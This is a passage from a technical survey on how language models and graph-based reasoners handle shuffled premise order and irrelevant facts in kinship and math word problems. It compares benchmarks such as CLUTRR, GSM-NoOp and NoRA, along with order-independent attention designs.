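There is good reason to expect written reasoning to reduce order effects. Suppose a kinship list gives (Michael, sister, Dorothy) before (Donald, father, Michael). A model that answers at once has to combine the facts internally, although its vectors for the first fact contain nothing about Donald. A model that reasons in writing can look for a fact about Donald, write "Donald's father is Michael", and then look for a fact about Michael. Its text comes after the whole list, so each step can draw on every fact, and the model ends up rewriting the facts in chain order.

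Frydenlund's experiments support part of this argument. Given the previous node, the models could find the next one in a shuffled list so easily that they learned little besides this lookup. Choosing the right branch at the start remained difficult, and writing the path forwards could not help because that choice came first. A model would have to write down its search before choosing a branch. However, Frydenlund cites earlier work in which writing out a depth-first search did not let small transformers handle larger graphs.

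A model benefits from written steps only if they come before the answer. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to state their answer either before or after their reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B solved only about 23% of GSM8K problems when the answer came first, and its accuracy across three benchmarks showed a relative drop of up to 67%. LLaDA, a diffusion model that can fill in later words before earlier ones, scored about 55% on GSM8K with either order. The experiment changed the order of the output but not the premises, so it supports reasoning before answering in general but does not measure sensitivity to premise order.

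The direct evidence is less encouraging, at least for older models. Chen and colleagues asked for written proofs in their prompts and still found large order effects. Ge and colleagues compared prompts that contained examples with prompts that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5-turbo gained from a systematic order over a random one.

| Task | Systematic order | Gain with examples only | Gain with written steps |
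|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Breadth-first | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Cycle | Breadth-first | 13.9 | 10.4 |
| Path through every node | Depth-first | 27.5 | 17.9 |
| Order that respects all arrows | Depth-first | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| Shortest path | Breadth-first | 19.3 | 28.6 |

Writing out steps reduced the gain from ordering clearly on one task and slightly on two others. On shortest paths, it raised accuracy in both orders, but much more in the breadth-first order, so the gap widened. A model that writes out its steps still has to choose which fact to use next, and the order of the list may have influenced GPT-3.5-turbo's choices, as it did the models' choices in the logic problems.

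Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, may do better because they can notice a mistake and backtrack. The gpt-oss models, run at medium reasoning effort, were the most accurate in Herbst and colleagues' tests and generally more robust to changes in how the graph was written. But they are also larger than the Qwen and G1 models and were trained differently, so their advantage may not come from the reasoning. GPT-5.4's high consistency at high reasoning effort is also inconclusive, because Jiang and Zhai's prompts contained a clue to the answer.

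A cleaner experiment would test one current model with reasoning on and off, using the same kinship triples in chain order and in several shuffled orders, and repeat identical prompts to measure random variation. If written steps work by breaking a long chain into single lookups, turning reasoning on should shrink the order effect most on long chains without noise. The effect should shrink less when irrelevant facts branch off the chain, because the model must then also select which branch to follow.

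## Large language models given irrelevant facts

Adding an irrelevant fact to a prompt tests whether a language model can ignore it. Most researchers have tested this with school math word problems, adding a sentence that does not change the answer. The models get no extra training, so a loss of accuracy reflects how they handle the altered prompt.

### Early tests with word problems

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a test made by adding irrelevant sentences to 100 problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24, with or without the added sentence that Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago.

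Code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family, solved 95.0% of the original problems when prompted to reason step by step, and 72.4% of the problems with an irrelevant sentence added. It got only 6% of the problems right every time, across all the added sentences the team tried. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on another topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence was about a character's sister or neighbour than when it was about a stranger.

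The model could give a wrong answer even when it didn't use the added number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When the problem included a sentence about what her neighbour buys every 10 months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

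In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave models maths problems with an added clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table shows percentage accuracy on these problems, called GSM-NoOp, and on similar problems without the extra clause.

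| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is a record of how models performed then.

### Objections to the two tests

Shi and colleagues included in GSM-IC only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so the problems were not a random sample. With the same prompt, code-davinci-002 solved about 60% of an ordinary set of GSM8K problems, so some of the selected problems were probably close to the hardest it could solve. Almost any change might have made it fail on those, and the study did not use a harmless sentence as a control.

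The figure of 6% also sounds worse than it is. Like worst-order accuracy, it can only fall as the number of versions grows, and the team tested about 40 per problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 for only 13% of the problems.

Some GSM-NoOp clauses are ambiguous. One question asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but o1-mini and o1-preview both gave $39, the difference in cost for the food left after the donation. A careful reader might do the same, since the question makes the donation a condition. The kiwi question is fairer, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect how many there are.

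Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, in the prompt. Although these examples showed the right method, the stronger models still did about as badly. But adding a clause after eight versions without it may also suggest that the clause matters to the answer.

The added clause may also lower accuracy simply by making the problem longer and adding another number. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated these effects from that of the misleading content. The original GSM-NoOp problems were never released, so they wrote new ones, plus control problems with neutral clauses of the same length and containing the same numbers. On Llama-3.3-70B, the neutral clauses lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and the misleading ones by about 1.5 to 2 times as much. At least half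 of the loss may therefore come from adding any clause with a number in it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Qu and Gomes also looked for where the error arises inside Llama-3.3-70B. They describe four stages: the model strips away the story, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. They copied internal states between prompts, measured how the answer changed, and found that the misleading clauses disrupted the planning stage. In the kiwi problem, this would mean that the model plans a subtraction it should not make and then carries it out correctly.

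The team traced the problem to a small set of attention heads. Strengthening the heads that counteract the wrong plan corrected 51% of the failures. Switching off heads from the same set made accuracy collapse on problems the model normally solves, so the model also uses these heads in its ordinary reasoning. The problem may arise elsewhere in other models or tasks, since Yang and colleagues found that distractors affected both the choice of steps and the arithmetic.

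Two tests in Bangla show larger losses than Qu and Gomes found. *DistractMath-BN*, the test set in *DAGGER*, adds distractors to word problems. Models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points and used about 3,100 tokens per problem, compared with 600 for standard models. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small standard model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the main one, and models made errors on 46% to 94% of problems with these distractors.

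*BanglaMATH* (2025) uses Bangla math problems from grades 6 to 8. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two best models on the original problems, both lost about 20% in accuracy when the problems contained two distractors. Models may be weaker in Bangla than in English, so these losses could overstate the effect in English.

The effect can be much larger when the noise is more than a sentence. *Lost in the Noise* tested models with unrelated documents, old chat histories and passages chosen to resemble useful evidence. Across 11 data sets, current reasoning models lost up to 80% of their performance. Letting them use more computation while answering made their results on noisy inputs worse.

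In recent tests, capable models lost roughly 10 to 20 points of accuracy when a word problem included one or two unneeded facts. The range is loose because the studies differ in language, difficulty and models. None of them included the strongest models of late 2026, whose losses can't be inferred from those of GPT-4o and o1-mini in 2024.

Test results are more consistent on which facts do harm. Facts that resemble the needed ones do the most, both in Shi and colleagues' 2023 results and in *DAGGER*. Kinship noise fits this description because every noise fact is a family relation and may mention someone on the chain.

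### Noise in kinship problems

Zhang and colleagues ran a noise test on CLUTRR families using a symbolic solver, a program that applies written kinship rules, rather than prompted language models. They altered the family graphs behind the stories and gave them to two versions of the solver. One version first finds the paths between the two people in the query, while the other uses all the facts at once.

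There were seven types of noise. The invented examples in the table show how each could affect Donald's family if Dorothy's son Kevin and Kevin's son Leo are already in the graph.

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a relation off the chain | (Kevin, son, Leo) becomes (Leo, son, Kevin) | A false fact |
| Change a relation off the chain | (Kevin, son, Leo) becomes (Kevin, uncle, Leo) | A false fact |
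| Add a relation between two people off the chain | (Kevin, brother, Leo) | Leo is both son and brother |
| Add a relation between two people on the chain | (Donald, sister, Dorothy) | Dorothy is both aunt and sister |
| Add a person with one relation | (Donald, father, Paul) | Donald has two fathers |
| Add a person with two relations | (Donald, sister, Vera), (Vera, mother, Dorothy) | Dorothy is both aunt and mother |
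| Add two unconnected people | (Alice, husband, Peter) | No conflict |

Because Zhang and colleagues chose the relations at random, this noise can contradict the family, unlike CLUTRR's own noise facts.

The team made 100 altered families for each type of noise and 100 for each number of noise elements. The version that finds paths did at least as well as the other version on every type. Its accuracy stayed high as the amount of noise grew, while the other version's fell significantly. The other version had particular trouble with relations added between two people already in the graph, even when the resulting conflict was irrelevant to the question.

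The scoring rule accepts any matching answer, which favours the first version because that version works out a separate answer for each path. The original chain stays intact, so the right answer should nearly always be among them. If the graph contains (Donald, sister, Dorothy), the solver can answer both "sister" and "aunt" and still score full marks. The flat curve is therefore only weak evidence that the solver can tell which path to use.

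Zhang and colleagues tested language models on CLUTRR's prose stories, but without adding noise. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, for four ways of prompting. The last two also include worked examples, and the vote is taken over five answers.

| Model | Question only | With examples | Step by step | Step by step, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 36.5 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
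| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.9 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 28.6 | 31.9 | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 73.2 | 67.4 | 70.2 | 71.1 |

A different prompt more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy at minimal reasoning effort but made little difference at medium effort. A noise test with a single prompt could therefore give a misleading estimate, particularly for models that answer without much reasoning. Faulty and ambiguous stories also limit the scores, so even 73% may understate what GPT-5 can do.

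Jwa and colleagues' November 2026 study is the closest test of current models with unneeded kinship facts. Six of the seven models did better when given only the needed facts. CLUTRR's generator could support a fuller test, in which an experimenter adds one, two, four or eight true facts of a single type to the same chain and compares the results with those from adding equally long sentences unrelated to family. The difference would show how much harm comes from the family relations rather than the extra length.

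### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

A noise fact in a question is true, and the model only has to ignore it, but it has to notice or work around a mistake in its own reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to a planted mistake. If the mistake changes "3 more apples" to "7 more apples", the model can continue as if the step were right, correct it openly, or use the right number without comment.

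Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first part of a worked solution and asked them to finish it. An arithmetic error in that part lowered accuracy by 18 points on average. Ministral 3B, a small model, lost 58 points and GPT 5.2 lost 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained a point. Irrelevant remarks in an otherwise correct solution lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. This does not show that models can ignore irrelevant facts in a question, because the partial solution already showed which facts were relevant. In the paper's printed example, the partial solution also contains the final answer.

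von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the models' own reasoning instead. They interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through problems that all nine could solve, and inserted things like a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models mostly recovered, often after writing something like "Wait". Recovery took effort, though. After a Wikipedia paragraph, the reasoning was on average more than three times its original length.

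The most harmful change was a paraphrase that kept the meaning of the reasoning. After it, the share of the models' sentences that expressed doubt fell from about 15% to under 8%. The models continued in the more confident style and made more mistakes. This suggests that they recover partly by expressing doubt about what they have just written. A true but irrelevant fact may not prompt the same doubt, since it contains no error.

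### What prompt tests can show about deployed models

A prompt test can show that a model fails on particular inputs, but the cause is harder to identify because developers rarely disclose all their training data. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model may have memorised some of its problems. That would inflate the model's score on the original problems and make the alterations seem more harmful than they are.

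Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected memorisation because most of their models did better on the original problems than on versions with new names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that comparison with 20 of the models and found a statistically reliable change in only eight. The new versions also had larger numbers, which accounted for the change in four of those eight. They did not retest the irrelevant clauses. Memorisation is a smaller concern for GSM-NoOp because the scores without the clause also come from problems with new names and numbers.

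The kiwi problem has been public since October 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on it and on explanations of the trick. A correct answer could therefore come from memorisation, and is little evidence that the model can ignore an irrelevant clause in a new problem. Newly written problems, like those of Qu and Gomes, are a better test.

Using an irrelevant fact is not always a failure of logic. School problems usually contain only what is needed, so it is reasonable to treat every number as relevant. Extra context can also be a useful hint. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was given a sentence to continue about the language people speak in Argentina, and its top guesses included "love" and "football". When the prompt also stated that the main language in Russia is Russian, the top guesses became words related to Spanish. The statement about Russia does not contain the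 answer, but it shows what kind of answer is needed.

An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by telling the model that some facts may be unnecessary. If accuracy recovers, the model had probably treated the extra fact as a hint; otherwise, it probably has trouble selecting facts. In Shi and colleagues' test, the instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy, so treating extra facts as hints explains at most part of that model's loss. Kinship triples are well suited to repeating this comparison with current models, because a list of family relations implies less strongly than a word problem does that every fact is needed.

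## Changing the model or its input instead of the training data

Training on noisy or reordered data makes a network less likely to depend on order or noise, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Other systems use a design in which the facts have no order or the reasoning step never receives unneeded facts. These designs have other weaknesses, often in how well the system reads the story.

### Why graph models react to loops

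A graph model pools the messages from each person's neighbours, so the listing order doesn't matter, but an extra fact adds a message. Suppose each person in Donald's family starts with a number, 1 for Donald and 0 for everyone else. In each round, people add their neighbours' numbers to their own. The table shows Dorothy's number.

| Family graph | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
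| Donald, Michael, Dorothy | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| With Alice and Peter, unconnected | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| With Dorothy's son Kevin | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| With a loop through Ruth | 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The island never changes Dorothy's number, and the dead end changes it only in round 4, after Donald's number has travelled to Kevin and back. The loop changes it in round 3 because it lets Donald's number reach Dorothy by two routes. A network trained only on graphs without loops has not been trained on such doubled messages. Similarly, SGCN and RGCN handled dead ends and islands well but lost most of their accuracy on loops.

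The example is simpler than a real network, where everyone starts with a vector and Kevin's would reach Dorothy in the first round. Taking the maximum would remove the effect here, since Dorothy's number would be 1 with or without the loop. But in a real family, the route through Ruth carries different relations, and a maximum could pick values from the wrong one.

### Extracting the facts and applying written rules

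A system that reasons over a graph must first extract it from the story. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, GPT-3 extracts the facts and a logic program applies handwritten rules about family relationships. The program treats the facts as a set, so their order cannot affect its answer.

One story from the paper's prompts shows the steps. Verdie says goodbye to her dad Henry and goes next door with her sister Amanda. Amanda, who is Henry's daughter, then visits her grandfather Kyle. Suppose the question is how Kyle is related to Verdie.

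1. One prompt asks GPT-3 for the family relations. The correct output is (Verdie, father, Henry), (Verdie, sister, Amanda), (Henry, daughter, Amanda) and (Amanda, grandfather, Kyle).
2. A separate prompt asks for everyone's gender. Verdie and Amanda are female, and Henry and Kyle are male.
3. The rules turn "sister" into "sibling" and "grandfather" into "grandparent". A sibling's grandparent is also one's own, so Kyle is Verdie's grandparent.
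4. Kyle is male, so the answer is "grandfather".

In this story the gender prompt is unnecessary, because the rules can infer from the word "grandfather" that Kyle is male. The prompt matters when a story uses neutral words, as in another example that describes Shirley and Edward only as siblings. There, the program needs Edward's gender to call him a brother. The printed rules also don't infer gender from "wife" or "husband", and first names can mislead. In a version of the gender prompt that Zhang and colleagues used, a man takes "his wife Henry" out to dinner, and the example output lists Henry as female.

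On the 400 corrected CLUTRR stories, GPT-3's reading errors, not the rules, caused all the wrong answers that did not come from faulty test items. The table sorts these 21 errors.

| Reading error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the wrong order | 3 | Erasmus's father becomes his son |
| Relation in a form the rules don't recognise | 4 | "Mom" instead of "mother" |
| Relation attached to the wrong person | 3 | A father's wife becomes his son's wife |
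| Mishandled unnamed person | 6 | Two siblings mention their mother, and one sibling becomes the other's mother |
| Missing fact | 5 | A newly married couple is left out |

The researchers fixed two of the three errors with the order of names by restoring a missing full stop. So a trivial change to the text can still change the answer, even though order does not affect the logic program at all.

Longer chains of facts are also more likely to include a reading error. The 400 stories contained about 1,500 facts, so GPT-3 made a damaging error on roughly 1.4% of them. At that rate, about 13% of ten-fact stories would contain at least one such error. On CLUTRR-S, a version with plain sentences such as "Carol is a sister of Helen", the same system got 562 of 563 items right, including those with noise. Extra facts did not harm the reasoning step when the sentences were easy to read.

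### Searching for paths between two people

One wrong fact can stop a logic program from giving any answer. If GPT-3 reverses the first fact in Verdie's story, Verdie becomes Henry's parent. But Henry is Amanda's parent, and Verdie is Amanda's sister, so the rules also imply that Henry is Verdie's parent. Two people can't be each other's parents under the rules, so the program has no solution.

Zhang and colleagues' method limits each such error to the paths that contain it. The method calls a language model once to extract the people, their genders, the relations and the question. A depth-first search then lists every path between the two people in the question, and a logic program or a language model works out an answer for each path separately. In Verdie's story, one path runs through Amanda alone and another through Henry and Amanda. Reversing the fact about Henry affects only the second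 path, so the first still gives "grandfather".

The table shows results, in per cent, for this method and for Zhang and colleagues' version of the 2023 system on the original CLUTRR stories. Both use a logic program for the reasoning.

| Model that extracts the facts | All facts together | Path by path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| o1-mini | 20.2 | 65.9 |
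| GPT-5, minimal effort | 2.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 44.0 | 72.3 |

The path search explains little of this advantage. When the team removed it from their system with GPT-4o, accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 67.2%. Most of the gain probably comes from a better extraction prompt. The very low scores in the middle column also suggest that a prompt written for one model can work badly with another.

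Path search helped much more when GPT-4o did the reasoning as well as the extraction. In that setup, removing it lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 50.7%. Unneeded facts don't harm a logic program unless they contradict the others, but a language model seems to benefit when a search removes them first.

In 39 of the 1,048 stories, extraction left no path between the two people, and the system got every one wrong. Another 697 had only one path, so no other path could make up for an error. For the rest, trying every path did better than using only the shortest. Based on the published figures, overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 68% as a result, though the scoring rule also favors methods that give several answers.

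Both systems need written rules. Zhang and colleagues did not run the logic program on their Chinese kinship test because rules for the more than 500 possible Chinese kinship titles would be hard to write. Their other version avoids this by letting a language model do the reasoning. Strong reasoning models may not need either, since GPT-5 at medium effort did slightly better when asked the question directly than with any version of the pipeline.

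### Removing order inside a language model

A language model can also read the facts as text without receiving their order. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the position numbers and the attention mask of an existing model. The user marks which pieces of the prompt form a set. The pieces in a set all start from the same position number, and the numbering of the text after them continues from the end of the longest piece.

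| Token | Donald | father | Michael | Michael | sister | Dorothy | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| New position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The new mask also stops the tokens in one fact from using information from another. Tokens after the list, such as those in the question, can still use all the facts.

The proof follows from how attention works. Each token's result is a weighted sum over the tokens it can attend to, and the weights depend only on the tokens' contents and positions. Swapping two whole facts changes neither the tokens' position numbers nor which tokens each one can attend to, so every sum keeps the same terms. The same holds in the next layer. Within a fact, the positions still distinguish "Donald's father is Michael" from "Michael's father is Donald".

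Besides its effect on order, the mask links each relation to the right people. Suppose one list contains (A, father, B) and (C, sister, D), and another contains (A, sister, B) and (C, father, D). Both have A and C in position 1, "father" and "sister" in position 2, and B and D in position 3. If every token could use every other token, the model could not distinguish the two families. With the mask, the model combines "father" with A and B in the first list and with C and D in the second.

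McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions without further training, treating the answer options as a set. On 9,741 commonsense questions, accuracy stayed within the range produced by the normal and reversed orders for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. On the harder MMLU exam questions, they compared several models' accuracy using the method with their accuracy in each of the 24 possible orders of the options. With the method, the Llama 2 models did about as well as in a typical order or better, but Llama 3 did as badly as in its worst order.

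The team suggests three reasons for the loss. The new mask removes some computation, the tokens of each option no longer carry information about the other options, and the model was not trained on this format. In a test with ten documents, one of which contained the answer, treating the documents as a few separate groups worked better than separating all ten, which is consistent with a trade-off.

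The second reason could matter more for kinship than for multiple choice. A model can often judge an answer option on its own, but it must combine facts to answer a kinship question. With this mask, the model cannot combine the facts about Donald and Michael until it reaches the text after the list. The design resembles the Deep Sets formula because it encodes each fact separately and combines them in later tokens.

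### Training the model on the new format

Fine-tuning can help a model handle the unfamiliar format. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained a model on prompts in this format and report better accuracy and robustness to answer order on MMLU and two other question sets.

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) also retrains existing models, with a somewhat different mask. Tokens in the prompt can use information from later tokens as well as earlier ones, but the members of a set still cannot use each other directly. Facts could still interact indirectly before the model writes its answer, because a question token can take in information from one fact in one layer, and another fact can draw on that question token in the next.

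The table shows accuracy in per cent for Gemma 2B, a small language model, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned each version separately on each set. The second row gives worst-order accuracy.

| Version | PIQA | ARC | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average order | 84.1 | 55.2 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Ordinary, worst order | 76.8 | 23.7 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
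| No information about word order | 74.5 | 32.1 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| New positions without the set mask | 81.2 | 51.3 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| New positions with the set mask | 84.3 | 57.8 | 79.9 | 75.4 |

The last three versions score the same in every order. Removing all word order hurts accuracy, as it did for the bag of embeddings on kinship triples. With both changes, the model slightly outperforms the ordinary one even in an average order. Across five models and four question sets, and with some extra general training, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model in 18 of 20 comparisons on average order and in all 20 on worst order. After retraining, order independence did not visibly reduce accuracy on these tasks.

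An alternative is to run an ordinary model on every order of the input and take a majority vote. Set-LLM did better than this in 16 of 20 comparisons. It also needs only one run, while voting over k items needs k! runs, which would be millions for a ten-fact kinship list.

The guarantee also needs precise arithmetic. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total, and these differences can grow from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained in 16-bit arithmetic but evaluated in slower 32-bit arithmetic, where they found no inconsistencies. Graph models that add up messages have the same rounding problem in principle.

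Egressy and Stühmer suggest applying the method to graphs written as sets of edges, but their experiments cover only multiple choice. It is an open question whether a model retrained this way could follow a ten-fact kinship chain. The method also doesn't remove unneeded facts from the prompt.

### Learning to join relations

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (November 2026) addresses the combining step directly. Its attention layer keeps a state for every pair of people instead of one for each person or word. To update the pair (Donald, Dorothy), the layer checks every other person as a possible link. Michael is a good candidate because (Donald, Michael) holds "father" and (Michael, Dorothy) holds "sister", which together make "aunt".

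Ordinary attention would give each candidate w, with score s(w), the weight

e^(s(w)/T) / Σ_v e^(s(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all candidates v, and T, the temperature, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the best one. Suppose the right candidate scores 1, all others score 0 and T is 0.2. With 10 candidates, the right one gets 94% of the weight. With 1,000, it gets only 13%, although no wrong candidate has become more plausible. Unneeded facts can do harm in this way simply by adding people to the story.

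The new layer uses the limit as T approaches zero, so it keeps only the best score and the number of candidates that share it. It passes on yes-or-no comparisons between such counts. The layer runs in a loop, and each pass can double its reach by joining routes found in the previous one, so four passes can cover a chain of up to 16 facts. After each pass, the layer rebuilds its state from the input and the yes-or-no results, so small numerical errors do not build up.

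Given the family graphs of the CLUTRR stories, the layer answered every question with k = 5 to 10 correctly and learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules. Its only errors were on the nine short stories for which those rules give two answers. Unlike the systems with a logic program, it learned the rules from the answers.

Results were much lower when the input was text. A language model with 7 billion parameters read the stories, and training changed only the new layer and a small component connecting it to the model. Accuracy rose from 33.3% for the language model alone to 64.6%. This is higher than the paper's figures for Llama 3 70B (56.3%), GPT-4o (57.6% to 61.9%) and every other system it lists without hand-written rules, except frontier reasoning models, the best of which scored 73.2%.

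The difference between the graph and text results again suggests that reading the text is the main source of errors. Some of those errors come from mistakes in the benchmark itself. The GPT-3 system also scored in the sixties on the original clean stories but almost perfectly on corrected ones, so a similar score on the original text may reflect near-perfect reasoning.

A test with simpler sentences supports this. The language model read statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" in eight wordings, two of which were absent from training, and had to say whether one person was another's ancestor. After training on at most 16 statements, the combined system answered every question correctly in all six training runs when the prompt contained 1,000 statements, while the accuracy of the language model alone fell to 44%. Checks on the trained weights also proved that the learned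 layers are correct for any number of statements, as long as the language model reads the statements correctly and the relations contain no cycles.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With n people there are n² pairs, each with about n possible links, so the work in each pass grows with n³. A ten-fact chain with 11 people requires about 1,300 checks per pass, while 1,000 people require about a billion.

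### When the answer does not lie on one path

Results on CLUTRR may not predict results on other kinds of problems. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (October 2025) points out that every rule needed for CLUTRR derives X's relation to Z from X's relation to Y and Y's relation to Z. Solving an item therefore means finding a path and repeatedly replacing two neighbouring relations with one. The paper argues that several of the strongest systems have this procedure built into their design, so high scores on CLUTRR do not show that they can reason about relations more generally.

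Its own benchmark, NoRA, includes problems that require facts outside the path. In a simplified version of one example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve, and the question is where Mary lives. The path from Mary to Rome runs through John, but having a child in Rome does not prove that Mary lives there. In NoRA, only minors have schoolmates, and minors live with their parents. The fact about Eve is therefore needed to show that John is a minor and that Mary lives in Rome, although Eve is not on the path.

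In CLUTRR, a fact in Eve's position would be noise, a dead-end branch that a robust solver should ignore. Zhang and colleagues' path search would discard it before the reasoning began. This step protects a system from noise on CLUTRR, but it would remove evidence that NoRA requires.

The NoRA team trained several models on problems with at most two off-path facts and at most six inference steps, then tested them on harder ones. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers on problems without ambiguous facts. For each type of model, it shows the version that did best with three or more off-path facts. "More backtracking" means more inference steps per person or thing than in training.

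| Model | Similar to training | More inference steps | More backtracking | More off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 80.0 | 82.2 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Relation-aware transformer | 80.0 | 49.3 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| EpiGNN | 53.9 | 71.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| NBFNet | 67.9 | 76.4 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| RGCN | 57.9 | 74.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Like the layer in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, the Edge Transformer keeps a state for each pair of items and updates it through a third item. It does well on CLUTRR, and its design does not restrict it to paths, but its score fell from 80% to 11% with more off-path facts. The graph models in the other three rows after the transformers did worse even on problems like those in training.

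A pair in NoRA can have several correct relations, and a model gets credit only if it names all of them and no others. The training problems included some off-path facts, so the drop shows only that the models could not handle more of them than they had seen in training. The off-path test also did not limit backtracking, which may have contributed to the low scores. The models still struggled on a second version of NoRA, even though its hard problems were built by joining training problems together, which guarantees that a model able to recombine what it has learned could solve them.

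The team did not test three of the systems the objection is aimed at. It excluded NCRL and R5 because they can only follow paths. It excluded CTP, the rule-learning method that Minervini and colleagues introduced in 2020, because it was too slow for so many rules and could not represent NoRA's constraints. For these three systems, the objection rests only on an argument about their design, though that argument is strong for NCRL and R5.

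Two reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, also had trouble, even with all the rules in the prompt. o3 was almost always right on problems without off-path facts, but got none right with three such facts and seven inference steps. It did slightly better on some problems with more steps, because these allowed shortcuts. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are not an estimate of how current systems would perform.

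*Attention at Absolute Zero* partly answers the objection, since its layer also learned tasks that do not reduce to following one path. One is 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of two-part conditions can all be true together. After training on problems with at most 16 variables, the layer made only one error on problems with 500 variables across three training runs. The layer can therefore do more than follow a path, but success on 2-SAT does not replace a test on NoRA, where the Edge Transformer's similar design was not enough.

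The objection applies to methods that make a system robust by discarding facts, and to using CLUTRR scores as evidence of general reasoning. It does not apply to removing the order in which facts are listed, because a NoRA story is also a set of facts, and Mary lives in Rome whether the story mentions Eve first or last.
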